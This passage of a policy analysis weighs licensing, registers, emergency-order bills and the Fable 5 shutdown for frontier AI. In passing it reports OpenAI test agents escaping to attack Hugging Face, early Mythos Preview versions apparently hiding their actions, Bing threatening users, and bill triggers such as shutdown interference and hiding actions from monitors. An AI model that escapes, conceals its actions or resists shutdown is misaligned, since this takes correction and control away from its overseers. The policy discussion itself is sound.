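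At a minimum, a company would test each model for dangerous abilities and for how well people can control it, and let outside experts examine it. Depending on the assessed risk, the company would then release the model without restrictions, release it with extra safeguards or withhold it. The company would repeat the assessment if anyone discovered something important after release, including a new way to improve the model's performance. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest that companies avoid large jumps in ability between generations of models.

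The EU's Code of Practice now contains much of this, but no licensing requirement. Anderljung and colleagues were cautious about licensing too. They thought self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, but warned that rules could stifle innovation or fall behind the technology. They defined a frontier model as any highly capable general-purpose model that "could" have sufficiently dangerous abilities, and admitted that this definition was too imprecise for a law.

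### How approval would work

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed procedure based mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. It also draws on the history of drug approval. In 1937 an American company shipped a liquid medicine for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required evidence that a drug was safe before it went on sale, but gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to reject the drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after another drug caused birth defects.

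*Certified Safe* proposes that a company enter the process if it plans to train a model with more than a certain amount of computation.

| Stage | What the company does | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Describes the model, gives a timetable, forecasts how its abilities will develop and shows that agreed safety and security measures are in place | Grants or refuses a "Training Authorization" |
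| During training | Trains the model under supervision and plans experiments to show that it meets each requirement | Lists the requirements for release in a "Certification Basis" |
| After training | Carries out the experiments | Checks the results against the requirements |
| Release and afterwards | Follows the conditions and keeps the required safety measures in place | Issues a "deployment card" with the conditions for legal release, and instructions for continued safety |

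The forecast gives the regulator something to compare with the model's actual progress. Imagine a provider that expects its next model to manage one-hour hacking tasks, measured in an expert's time, when training is half finished, and four-hour tasks at the end. At the halfway check, the model already manages four-hour tasks. Under a scheme like this, the company and the regulator might respond as follows:

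1. The provider reports the result and tightens its security at once, since it had planned its protections for a weaker model.
2. The regulator decides whether training may continue. It could allow this with more frequent checks, or order a pause until the provider understands why the forecast was wrong.
3. The provider submits a new forecast for the rest of the training.
4. The regulator adds a requirement to the Certification Basis, for instance that specialists who attack the filters for a week must fail to get a working exploit. The provider plans an experiment to test this.
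5. After training, the provider runs the experiment and the regulator checks it. If the filters fail, the provider can repair them and try again, or the regulator can limit the deployment card to vetted defenders.
6. After release, the provider watches for further surprises and reports them, and the regulator changes the card if necessary.

The regulator writes the Certification Basis during training, so it can add requirements for abilities nobody foresaw. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, the state might first learn of such an ability on the day customers get the model, from a report.

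*Certified Safe* warns that a company could evade the process by using an unapproved model internally. OpenAI, for example, never meant to release the research model that attacked Hugging Face in the break-ins of 2026, so a licence needed only for sale would not have covered it. A Training Authorization could have covered it, provided its conditions also governed how OpenAI tested the model.

Approving AI models would be harder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. *Certified Safe* points out that there had been only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with over ten million flights a year. But engineers understand well what keeps an aircraft in the air. For AI, *Certified Safe* lists two unsolved problems: writing a complete set of requirements, and finding experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them.

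### How much error to allow in a forecast

No company can forecast a model's abilities exactly, so the regulator has to decide how far a model may exceed its forecast before anyone has to act. If a provider forecasts 20 abilities and the regulator checks each one three times, it makes 60 comparisons. If each comparison has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm when the forecast is sound, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.975<sup>60</sup>, or 78%. A limit that seems reasonable for a single ability would therefore interrupt most training runs. With a 0.1% chance per comparison, the chance of at least one false alarm falls to about 6%.

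The looser limit might weaken oversight only slightly. If forecasting errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, it lets a model exceed its forecast by about 15 points instead of 10. The calculation treats the 60 comparisons as independent. Abilities tend to improve together, so false alarms would probably be rarer and come in clusters. But real errors may not follow a bell curve. A jump like GPT-3's in three-digit addition would exceed either limit.

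The limit on how far a model may exceed its expected score should vary by ability, and should be tightest for abilities that are both dangerous and close to the level at which they could cause serious harm. A model that is 15 points better than expected at translating French needs no special response, but an unexpected gain of three points could matter if it made the model useful to someone building a weapon.

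Companies could also avoid alarms by making high forecasts. A regulator could discourage this by requiring stronger security and more tests from any company that forecasts dangerous abilities. *Certified Safe* suggests that estimates at checkpoints can also show how predictable a training run is. If a model exceeded its forecast at every checkpoint, a regulator would have good reason to demand a wider safety margin at release, even if the final scores looked acceptable.

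### A register without a licence

A national register of models would be a lighter measure. A company would have to tell an authority that a model exists and keep the entry up to date, but would not need permission to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues propose registration as one way to give regulators a view of the industry.

For a model sold through an API, a useful entry would record:

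- which versions are in service, under what names and since when
- which cloud platforms resell the model
- whether customers can fine-tune it or connect it to tools
- which safeguards are running
- roughly how many developers use it, and in which critical industries
- whom officials can call in an emergency

Before restricting Fable 5, officials could have used such an entry to see which resellers and industries would lose access to it. A provider could fill in most of the entry from its own records, but it often doesn't know what its customers' products do or who uses them. China's app registration helps fill this gap by linking each registered product to a filed model.

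The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would create a register of companies instead of models. It would apply to frontier developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. These companies would have to pay a fee and file a statement of their identity, offices, main owners and contacts before they could develop, release or run a frontier model. The fine for failing to do so would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company of that size.

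The FRONTIER Act would also make developers publish a report on each new frontier model, with its release date, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments. Someone could build a basic register of models from these reports. But the bill doesn't require developers to name the cloud platforms that resell a model or estimate how many products depend on it.

### Three American bills

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, but it would not require approval for a release. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the California Democrat Ted Lieu, would require large providers to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Of the three bills, only the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar,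 would introduce approval regulation. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its text.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An "imminent catastrophic risk" from a frontier model | A serious incident that has already happened outside testing | Superintelligence, or any model trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
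| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, which the Secretary can renew | No end date for an order | A pause until the department has its full staff and clear rules; the ban is permanent |
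| Appeal | A hearing if the company asks within 10 days, with a decision within 30 days; federal court after a final order | A petition within 48 hours, with an answer within five days; federal appeals court within 60 days | None mentioned in the sponsors' summary |
| Status | Pending in a House committee in September 2026 | Introduced on July 23, 2026 | Introduced on September 23, 2026 |

In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed sponsors from both parties for the FRONTIER Act, which was then before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu's bill was introduced in the House as H.R. 9917. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders and Casar bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the three bills that has not become law when this Congress ends in early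 January 2027.

### What the FRONTIER Act would have changed for Fable 5

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would issue a formal order instead of an unexplained letter like the one Anthropic received. The Secretary would have to describe the source of the risk, what would end the order and, where a repair could help, what the company should do. Before a provisional order, the company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show the company the evidence and prove that it supported the order. The company could at any time ask the Secretary to lift the order, and would get an answer within 14 days.

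An order could apply only to particular customers, uses or ways of accessing the model. Officials could restrict an API's hacking functions and leave the rest running, if the provider could separate them.

Courts still could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. If the company took its full 10 days to ask for a hearing and the Secretary took 30 days to decide, the decision would come on day 40 and the final order might not come until day 45. The Fable 5 shutdown lasted about 18 days, so it could have ended without a court ruling under this bill too.

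The trigger is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, much as SB 53 does, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster, and an imminent one as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". Such a risk can be present for years when no disaster is close. Congress could fix this by requiring evidence that the harm itself is likely to happen soon.

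The FRONTIER Act would be the only legal basis on which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so they could no longer use export controls for that purpose. This limit on officials would protect only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, so the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against them, but the bill would not stop other officials from restricting them by other means. A new under secretary for AI security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it.

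The bill would also override some state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law. If Congress passed the bill with its current threshold, California could not close the gap by setting a lower threshold for its own disclosure rules.

### What a kill switch would and would not stop

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that run an AI system, offer it to others through an API or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The computing used to develop the system must have been worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. A large cloud reseller might be covered, but a ten-person company that makes a chat app for a furniture shop would not.

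The bill covers products built on a model more fully than the FRONTIER Act does. Homeland Security would have to consider rules for gradual measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. These measures resemble the corrections O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. After an order, the company would also have to tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affected them. The software company might then have time to switch the shop's chat app to another model before customers noticed.

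An order would require a "covered incident", however, and an alarming forecast or test result would not count. The incident could be a loss of control, interference with a shutdown, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably not have qualified, because answering a cleverly worded question does not clearly fit any of these categories. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face hack would have qualified, because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and the OpenAI models were being tested when they broke out.

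A company could go to court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime or risk fines of up to $20 million a day. If the Secretary didn't answer the company's petition within five days, the petition would count as refused.

### A pause that ends with a licence

Stan reports that the Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that matched people across a broad range of tasks. A model that matches people at many tasks but doesn't beat them at most could therefore fall outside the bill's definition.

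For other advanced models, the pause would start immediately. After the new department lifted it, companies would need a charter to build or sell such a model. They would submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, which could be difficult for Mythos Preview's hacking ability because it is closely tied to programming. People who broke the pause or the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

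The pause has no fixed end, and one condition for lifting it is that the department is "fully staffed". If the department had trouble finding experts, the pause would last longer.

Casar also drew attention to a ban on systems with "precursor" traits. Roll Call's examples are the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to change the system's own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has some force, since in rare cases early versions of Mythos Preview apparently hid what they had done. But Stan reports that the bill's official summary describes self-modification as a warning sign. If such a trait leads to a ban rather than closer monitoring, products already on sale could be withdrawn.

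### When an updated model counts as a new one

An API provider can replace a model overnight without changing its name. If only the first version needed approval, a company could get approval for a weak version and then improve it. Requiring approval for every change would prevent this, but developers would wait months for small repairs.

The FRONTIER Act would require a new report after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a company offers a model, if that change makes a new risk assessment necessary. Examples include adding a feature, letting customers fine-tune the model or publishing its weights. The definition is somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it needs an assessment. It also focuses more on how customers use the model than on the model itself. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished a simulated attack that the first version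 could not, but it might not count as a substantial modification if its functions stayed the same. The under secretary would have 180 days to write clearer criteria.

One sensible rule would be to run the same tests of dangerous abilities after each update and require a new review if a score rises too far. The regulator should compare the scores with those of the last version it reviewed. If it instead compared each version with the one before and allowed a rise of five points, ten updates that each added four points would raise a score by 40 points without a review.

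Changes by downstream developers need different rules, because no regulator could review every customer's fine-tuned version. The FRONTIER Act treats the decision to let customers fine-tune a model as the provider's own modification. The provider would assess the fine-tuning function once, and the company behind the chat app would not have to apply for anything. This is reasonable as long as the fine-tuned versions stay on the provider's servers, where the provider can test them and monitor their use. An emergency order would normally cover these versions too, so the chat app would lose its fine-tuned model along with the original.

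Connections between a model and a powerful agent are harder to supervise, because the agent may run on the customer's machines. Under *Certified Safe*'s scheme, a deployment card could forbid certain high-risk connections, and the provider could put the same restriction in its API contracts. The provider would still have to detect customers who ignored it.

### Who would carry out the reviews

The FRONTIER Act would leave much of the reviewing to private, government-licensed "independent verification organizations". Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The reviewer would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risks enough for its models' benefits to outweigh them. If new information or a newly discovered ability undermined an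 earlier conclusion, the reviewer would have to file another report within seven days. If the reviewer found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

This arrangement would let the government use experts it doesn't employ, but there may be few of them. The duty to hire a reviewer would begin only a year after the first organisation with enough capacity had received a licence, so it would never begin if none qualified. The largest developers would also choose their own reviewers, although the government would set rules on conflicts of interest and could revoke a reviewer's licence.

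Reviewers would have broad protection from lawsuits. A victim of a catastrophe could sue a reviewer only over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade more experts to do the work, since a single disaster could otherwise bankrupt them, but it also weakens their reason to be careful.

*Certified Safe* proposes that companies run the experiments and the regulator check them. This would require fewer officials, but they would need the skill to notice when a company's experiment was too easy. *Certified Safe* therefore calls for better evaluation techniques before any approval system begins, along with clearer conditions for release and better tracking of computing power. Without reliable tests, a reviewer could confirm that a company had followed the agreed procedure but not that its model was safe.

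## Arguments for and against faster or stricter oversight

Faster oversight means acting sooner, such as by passing a law this year instead of next, examining a model before customers get it, or responding within hours to a dangerous flaw. Stricter oversight means demanding more of companies, such as harder tests, outside inspectors or a licence. A rule that companies must report every escaped model within a day would be fast but not very demanding, while a licence that took a year to get would be strict and slow. The order against Claude Fable 5 was both fast and strict, and officials had about a day to check the evidence for it. People often treat an argument for speed as an argument for strictness, or the reverse.

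### Abilities that appear only in use

*Why we should regulate AI before development*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that testing a model before release is necessary but not enough. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and tried to seduce or manipulate others after its launch, and people got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release. Other developers can also make a tested model more dangerous, for example by fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards for as little as $200. The Centre therefore wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

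One counterargument is that testers who cannot find an ability in a finished model are even less likely to predict it in one that doesn't exist yet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude for this reason that rules based on judging risks in advance suit AI poorly. Hidden abilities are a better reason to monitor models after release and react quickly than to test them for longer beforehand.

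The Centre has a stronger case when the danger arises inside the company, because rules that begin at release come too late. A thief can steal a model that its developer has decided not to sell, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment.

Most of this disagreement is about facts. Nobody has good figures on how often testers miss a dangerous ability, or how long users then take to discover it. Companies could help by publishing which tests missed each dangerous ability found after release.

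### The cost of correcting a model late

Once a model is part of thousands of products, withdrawing it hurts people who did nothing wrong. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares a widely used AI system to a large bank. It describes a hypothetical AI system that serves hundreds of millions of people and handles billions of dollars of commerce a day. An attacker who misled the system, for instance by hiding instructions on web pages that it reads, could disrupt businesses throughout the economy, even if the model had no catastrophic abilities of its own.

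The Fable 5 shutdown gives some idea of what a late correction costs a provider. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts made before and after the shutdown order. The central forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The pessimistic forecast for its market value 90 days after going public fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, then recovered to about $720 billion when the order ended. In these forecasts, the order barely changed Anthropic's expected sales but made investing in the company riskier. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Neither source measures what customers lost.

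Opponents of early intervention can reply that late correction is disruptive mainly when a regulator's only option is a complete shutdown. A provider can often switch off one function or limit certain customers, and a developer can keep a second model ready. Narayanan and Kapoor add that heavy dependence on one model is dangerous in itself. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Requiring hospitals and banks to have a fallback would make corrections less disruptive without delaying any release.

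This reply works well for an ordinary fault in a model behind an API, but it fails for published weights, which nobody can withdraw. Drills could show how long businesses need to switch models. It is a question of fairness whether those businesses or the people exposed to the fault should bear the harm in the meantime.

### Competition and companies' own judgement

Companies that compete to release first have a reason to cut corners on safety. The Centre for Future Generations cites the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car look overcautious compared with its competitors. AI companies openly acknowledge this pressure. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators in but would slow its development only if the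 whole industry did. It also said that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that competition does not always reward carelessness. People can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, which quickly damages the maker's reputation. Harm from a social media feed is much harder to prove, and market pressure has done less to make feeds safe. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Models sold through APIs are probably closer to social media, because customers using a furniture shop's chatbot may not know whose model is answering them. This supports a rule that applies to all competitors, or at least one that makes harm easier to trace.

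A related argument is that companies should not be the only judges of their own risks. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) describes himself as cautious about new regulation but asks who would set the criteria if companies had to evaluate internal models before using them to build the next generation. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

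The best argument against faster or stricter oversight is that outsiders know less than the companies about what the models can do, and badly designed rules would leave them knowing even less. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the public's reliance on developers to discover the risks "may be disturbing", but expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even with strong regulation. If a law applied only to companies that found dangerous abilities in their models, companies would have a reason not to look. They might also train their models to do well on official tests, as the AI founder Siméon Campos warns in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Leniency for companies that promptly disclose what they find would reduce the first problem, and keeping test questions secret would reduce the second.

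Auditors could settle the factual part of this dispute by comparing companies' public claims with their internal records. But even an honest company that accepts a 1% risk of disaster accepts it on behalf of people it never asked. Some people think that only a public authority has the right to make that decision, and an audit cannot show whether they are correct.

### How soon to legislate

Some supporters of new laws think there is very little time left. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites some people who expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors without human help, as early as summer 2027. Hashim and colleagues doubt that Congress will act within months, though they don't rule it out, and they are more hopeful about the states. On November 18, 2026, a report commissioned by California's governor recommended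 that the state be able to cap recursive self-improvement and shut down models when a catastrophe is imminent. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to start working on the recommendations with legislators in January.

Lorica objects that nobody has defined what such a law would restrict. Programmers already use AI agents to improve the software that trains models. He asks whether the law would cover this, and whether it would matter if the agent ran experiments and chose the best results. A hurried law could forbid ordinary programming, or it could restrict almost nothing if companies found a way around the definition.

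A legislature could consider the two recommendations, an emergency power and a cap, separately. Unlike a cap, an emergency power doesn't require legislators to decide in advance which kinds of research are too dangerous, but it does need a clear trigger and a quick appeal. How soon AI will be able to improve itself is a factual question, but legislators may learn the answer too late to use it. Until then, people who worry more about failing to prevent a disaster will want to legislate earlier than people who worry more about passing an unnecessary law.

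### What a 30-day delay costs

Holding back a useful model also does harm, including to the people who protect computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point to older tools such as fuzzers, which find software flaws by feeding programs huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. They ended up helping defenders, who had better access to their own systems than attackers did. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* disputes that AI will develop like earlier inventions, but it also warns against slowing defenders while attackers improve.

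Chowdhury (2026) reports in *Mythos Blocked* that India had just gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing when the June 12 order cut it off.

Supporters of review reply that defenders can get a model before the public does. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that evaluation before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. But Executive Order 14409 allows the government up to 30 days of access before trusted partners receive a model, so a review under the order can delay defenders too.

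The two sides are weighing the harm a pre-release review could prevent against the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm if its provider releases it immediately, and a review finds and prevents that harm half the time. The review then saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million on average. If each day of delay costs $5 million in lost benefits, a 30-day review costs $150 million, $50 million more than it saves. If the review prevents the harm 80% of the time, it saves $160 million, $10 million more than it costs.

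| Change to the first example | Average saving | Cost of delay | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $150 million | −$50 million |
| The review catches 80% of problems | $160 million | $150 million | +$10 million |
| The review takes 15 days | $100 million | $75 million | +$25 million |
| The chance of harm is 0.5% | $25 million | $150 million | −$125 million |
| The chance of harm is 5% | $250 million | $150 million | +$100 million |
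| The company would have spent 20 of the 30 days on its own tests anyway | $100 million | $50 million | +$50 million |

A quick review can be worth more than a slower one that catches more problems. With the other numbers unchanged, a 30-day review would have to catch 75% of problems to break even, while a 15-day review that caught only 40% would come out $5 million ahead.

The 30 days comes from an actual policy, but the chance of harm, its size, the success rate of the review and the daily cost of delay are invented, and nobody knows the true values. The daily cost is hard to estimate because customers can usually keep using the previous model, so they lose only the difference between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think calculations like this are a poor basis for policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the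 rules, but for AI disasters there is neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates of the risk often differ by factors of ten or more.

The calculation leaves out the cost of running the tests and the losses from holding back a safe model after a false alarm. It assumes that no competitor releases a similar model during the review, and that no criminal uses a flaw that defenders would have repaired with the model's help. It also leaves out a benefit of the review, which is what testers learn about the next model. Finally, it puts deaths and lost sales on the same scale.

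In the first example, the review saves $100 million on average, but it saves nothing 99 times out of 100 and $10 billion once. A government might reasonably pay more than the average saving for that protection, just as people pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to get back. Better evidence could narrow the range of plausible inputs, but how much to pay to avoid a rare disaster is a question of values. Opinion polls can show how cautious the public wants to be, but not how likely harm is.

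### Whether to regulate models, uses or companies

Some critics of stricter rules for models accept that AI needs regulation but think governments are regulating the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model's many uses have little in common except technical features such as the amount of computation used in training, so rules for the model are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Companies can also design around a technical rule. For example, when the EU restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers responded by using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the restricted ones.

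Narayanan and Kapoor use fraud as an example. A request to a model for a persuasive email does not reveal whether the customer is a marketer or a criminal. The criminal's own software combines the email with other harmless-looking steps, such as searching social media profiles for possible victims. Email filters and safer browsers can stop the attack, whereas a model that refused to write persuasive emails would mostly frustrate honest customers.

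Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules for uses can burden far more people than rules for models. HB 1709, a bill Texas legislators considered in 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write both, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Legislators also can't foresee every use. And if a model has learned during training to deceive people, its users can do little about it and may be among the people it deceives.

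Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop frontier models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A shipped drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, but a bank's failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A model behind an API is like the financial product because the provider keeps running it and can change it at any time.

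Under this approach, regulators could examine things that rules for models miss, such as how a company protects its research secrets, screens its staff and uses its own models. They also wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new. The company would report regularly on major new abilities in any of its systems, and sooner if it made a decision likely to add a lot of ability or risk. The proposal leaves open how strict the rules should be. A legislature could require only disclosure, also require a chief risk officer and outside auditors, or supervise AI companies as closely as nuclear power plants.

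A company might try to escape the rules by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that the law can already treat connected businesses as one, and that so few companies build frontier models that such tricks would be obvious. They admit that they have no very good solution to a harder objection, that dangerous abilities may spread to companies well below the threshold. Strict controls on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

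The three approaches can work together. If the furniture shop's chat app promises a refund and the shop refuses to pay it, consumer law can deal with the shop. If the model behind the app has learned to hide its actions, probably only the provider can discover and fix the problem. Wang and colleagues also accept rules for models in some cases, including for catastrophic risks that rules for uses cannot address. The remaining dispute is mostly about the facts of where each kind of harm begins and who can prevent it at the lowest cost.

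### Large firms and political power

Review may help the largest companies because they have the staff to handle it and the money to wait. A start-up with one product may run out of money during a month's delay that would do little harm to a company with ten. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that licences would reduce competition, and that if only a few companies could build the best models, only their researchers would have the access needed to study those models' safety properly. The secret American framework adds to small companies' disadvantage because few of them have seen it.

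A spending threshold like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would answer much of this objection by exempting start-ups, but it would not help a smaller company that wanted to grow into a serious competitor. The White House could end the secrecy by publishing the procedure. Data on new entrants and market shares could show how much a rule favours large firms, but people will still disagree about how much competition to give up for safety.

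The fear that governments will abuse their power is harder to answer. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more "extraordinary" if it restricts something because of harm that has not happened yet, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal processes of government. The more of these it does, the better the justification has to be. The order against Fable 5 seems to do all three.

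Kapoor and Narayanan give examples from the history of the internet. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations lifted those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restrictions on AI would keep expanding, because officials would have to control open-weight models and then individual releases to make the first rules work.

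The government's language about Fable 5 supports their concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that the model had "alignment" with American interests. This standard is so vague that it could cover both a hacking tool and a politically inconvenient answer.

Supporters of legislation can reply that officials can already control releases under what Conner calls a de facto licensing system, and that a statute with deadlines and appeals would give companies more protection than Anthropic had in June. This is a strong reply to people who object to arbitrary decisions, but not to people who object to government control of releases in general. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their opponents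 can say that people also have a claim to protection from a disaster that someone else's product might cause, and experiments can't settle which principle should prevail.

### Foreign models and the split of June 2026

Restrictions on American models may send customers, and attackers, to foreign models. This argument divided President Trump's allies in the technology industry in late June 2026, after the order against Anthropic and the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the country had chosen to win the AI race by encouraging innovation and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril." Two weeks earlier he had defended the order against Fable 5, saying it resulted from Anthropic's refusal to fix a flaw. He therefore seems to object to restrictions as a general policy rather than to every use of them.

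Axios found similar worries among executives and investors. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said competition between AI labs had helped drive rapid progress. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky expected investors to value AI companies less if the government could delay their best products. But Dan Shipper, head of the AI subscription company Every, called government involvement "super important", provided it balanced safety with broad access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Many of the people Axios spoke to wanted predictable rules instead of case-by-case decisions, so their disagreement was partly about how the government had acted.

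According to Axios, two security evaluations showed that Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models in cybersecurity. Axios also reported that Chinese models held several of the top places on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. "Caught up" seems too strong for long attacks, since Kimi K3 later completed far fewer steps than the best American models in NIST's test. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and those available to everyone at no more than a few months, and conclude that restrictions can't gain much time.

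A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. But open-source maintainers were slow to patch the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so extra time does little good without people to do the repairs. Researchers can measure how long the lead lasts and how quickly defenders can use it. The argument also depends on values. Some people want the United States to stay ahead of China even at some risk, while others would give up part of that lead for safer models.

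### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's ability to limit the damage from a shock and recover. They expect AI to be a "normal technology", one that spreads gradually and remains under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They argue that restricting who can have powerful models creates a single point of failure, because the protection disappears if someone steals a model's weights or learns to train a similar one cheaply. Better defences in hospitals or power grids would work against attacks carried out with any model, or with none.

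Narayanan and Kapoor propose that governments pay for AI-assisted security tests in schools and hospitals, reward people who report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They also support transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, so they agree with many supporters of stricter oversight on much of what it should include. However, they oppose licences and most other limits on who can obtain a model.

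They acknowledge that encouraging open-weight models would spread power more widely but could also make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. Early warning systems and better defences would help however AI develops.

The main practical objection to resilience is that it requires many organisations to spend money and cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the American government is not good at arranging this, and that ordering a single company to act is much easier. Some harms may also be too large to absorb. Faster DNA screening might prevent an engineered pandemic, but if one happened, the deaths would be irreversible. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's gradual effects so far do not prove that its later effects will be gradual. A review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell points out that the "normal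 technology" argument does not count against laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

Evidence could settle part of this dispute, especially whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, though the answer may differ between hacking and biology. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that evidence will soon bring experts to agree about superintelligence, so they favour policies that would still be useful, or at least harmless, if their own view of AI turned out to be wrong. Repairing a hospital's old software easily meets that standard. A short review that gives the hospital time to make the repair may meet it too, but an open-ended ban on releasing the model that found the flaw probably would not.
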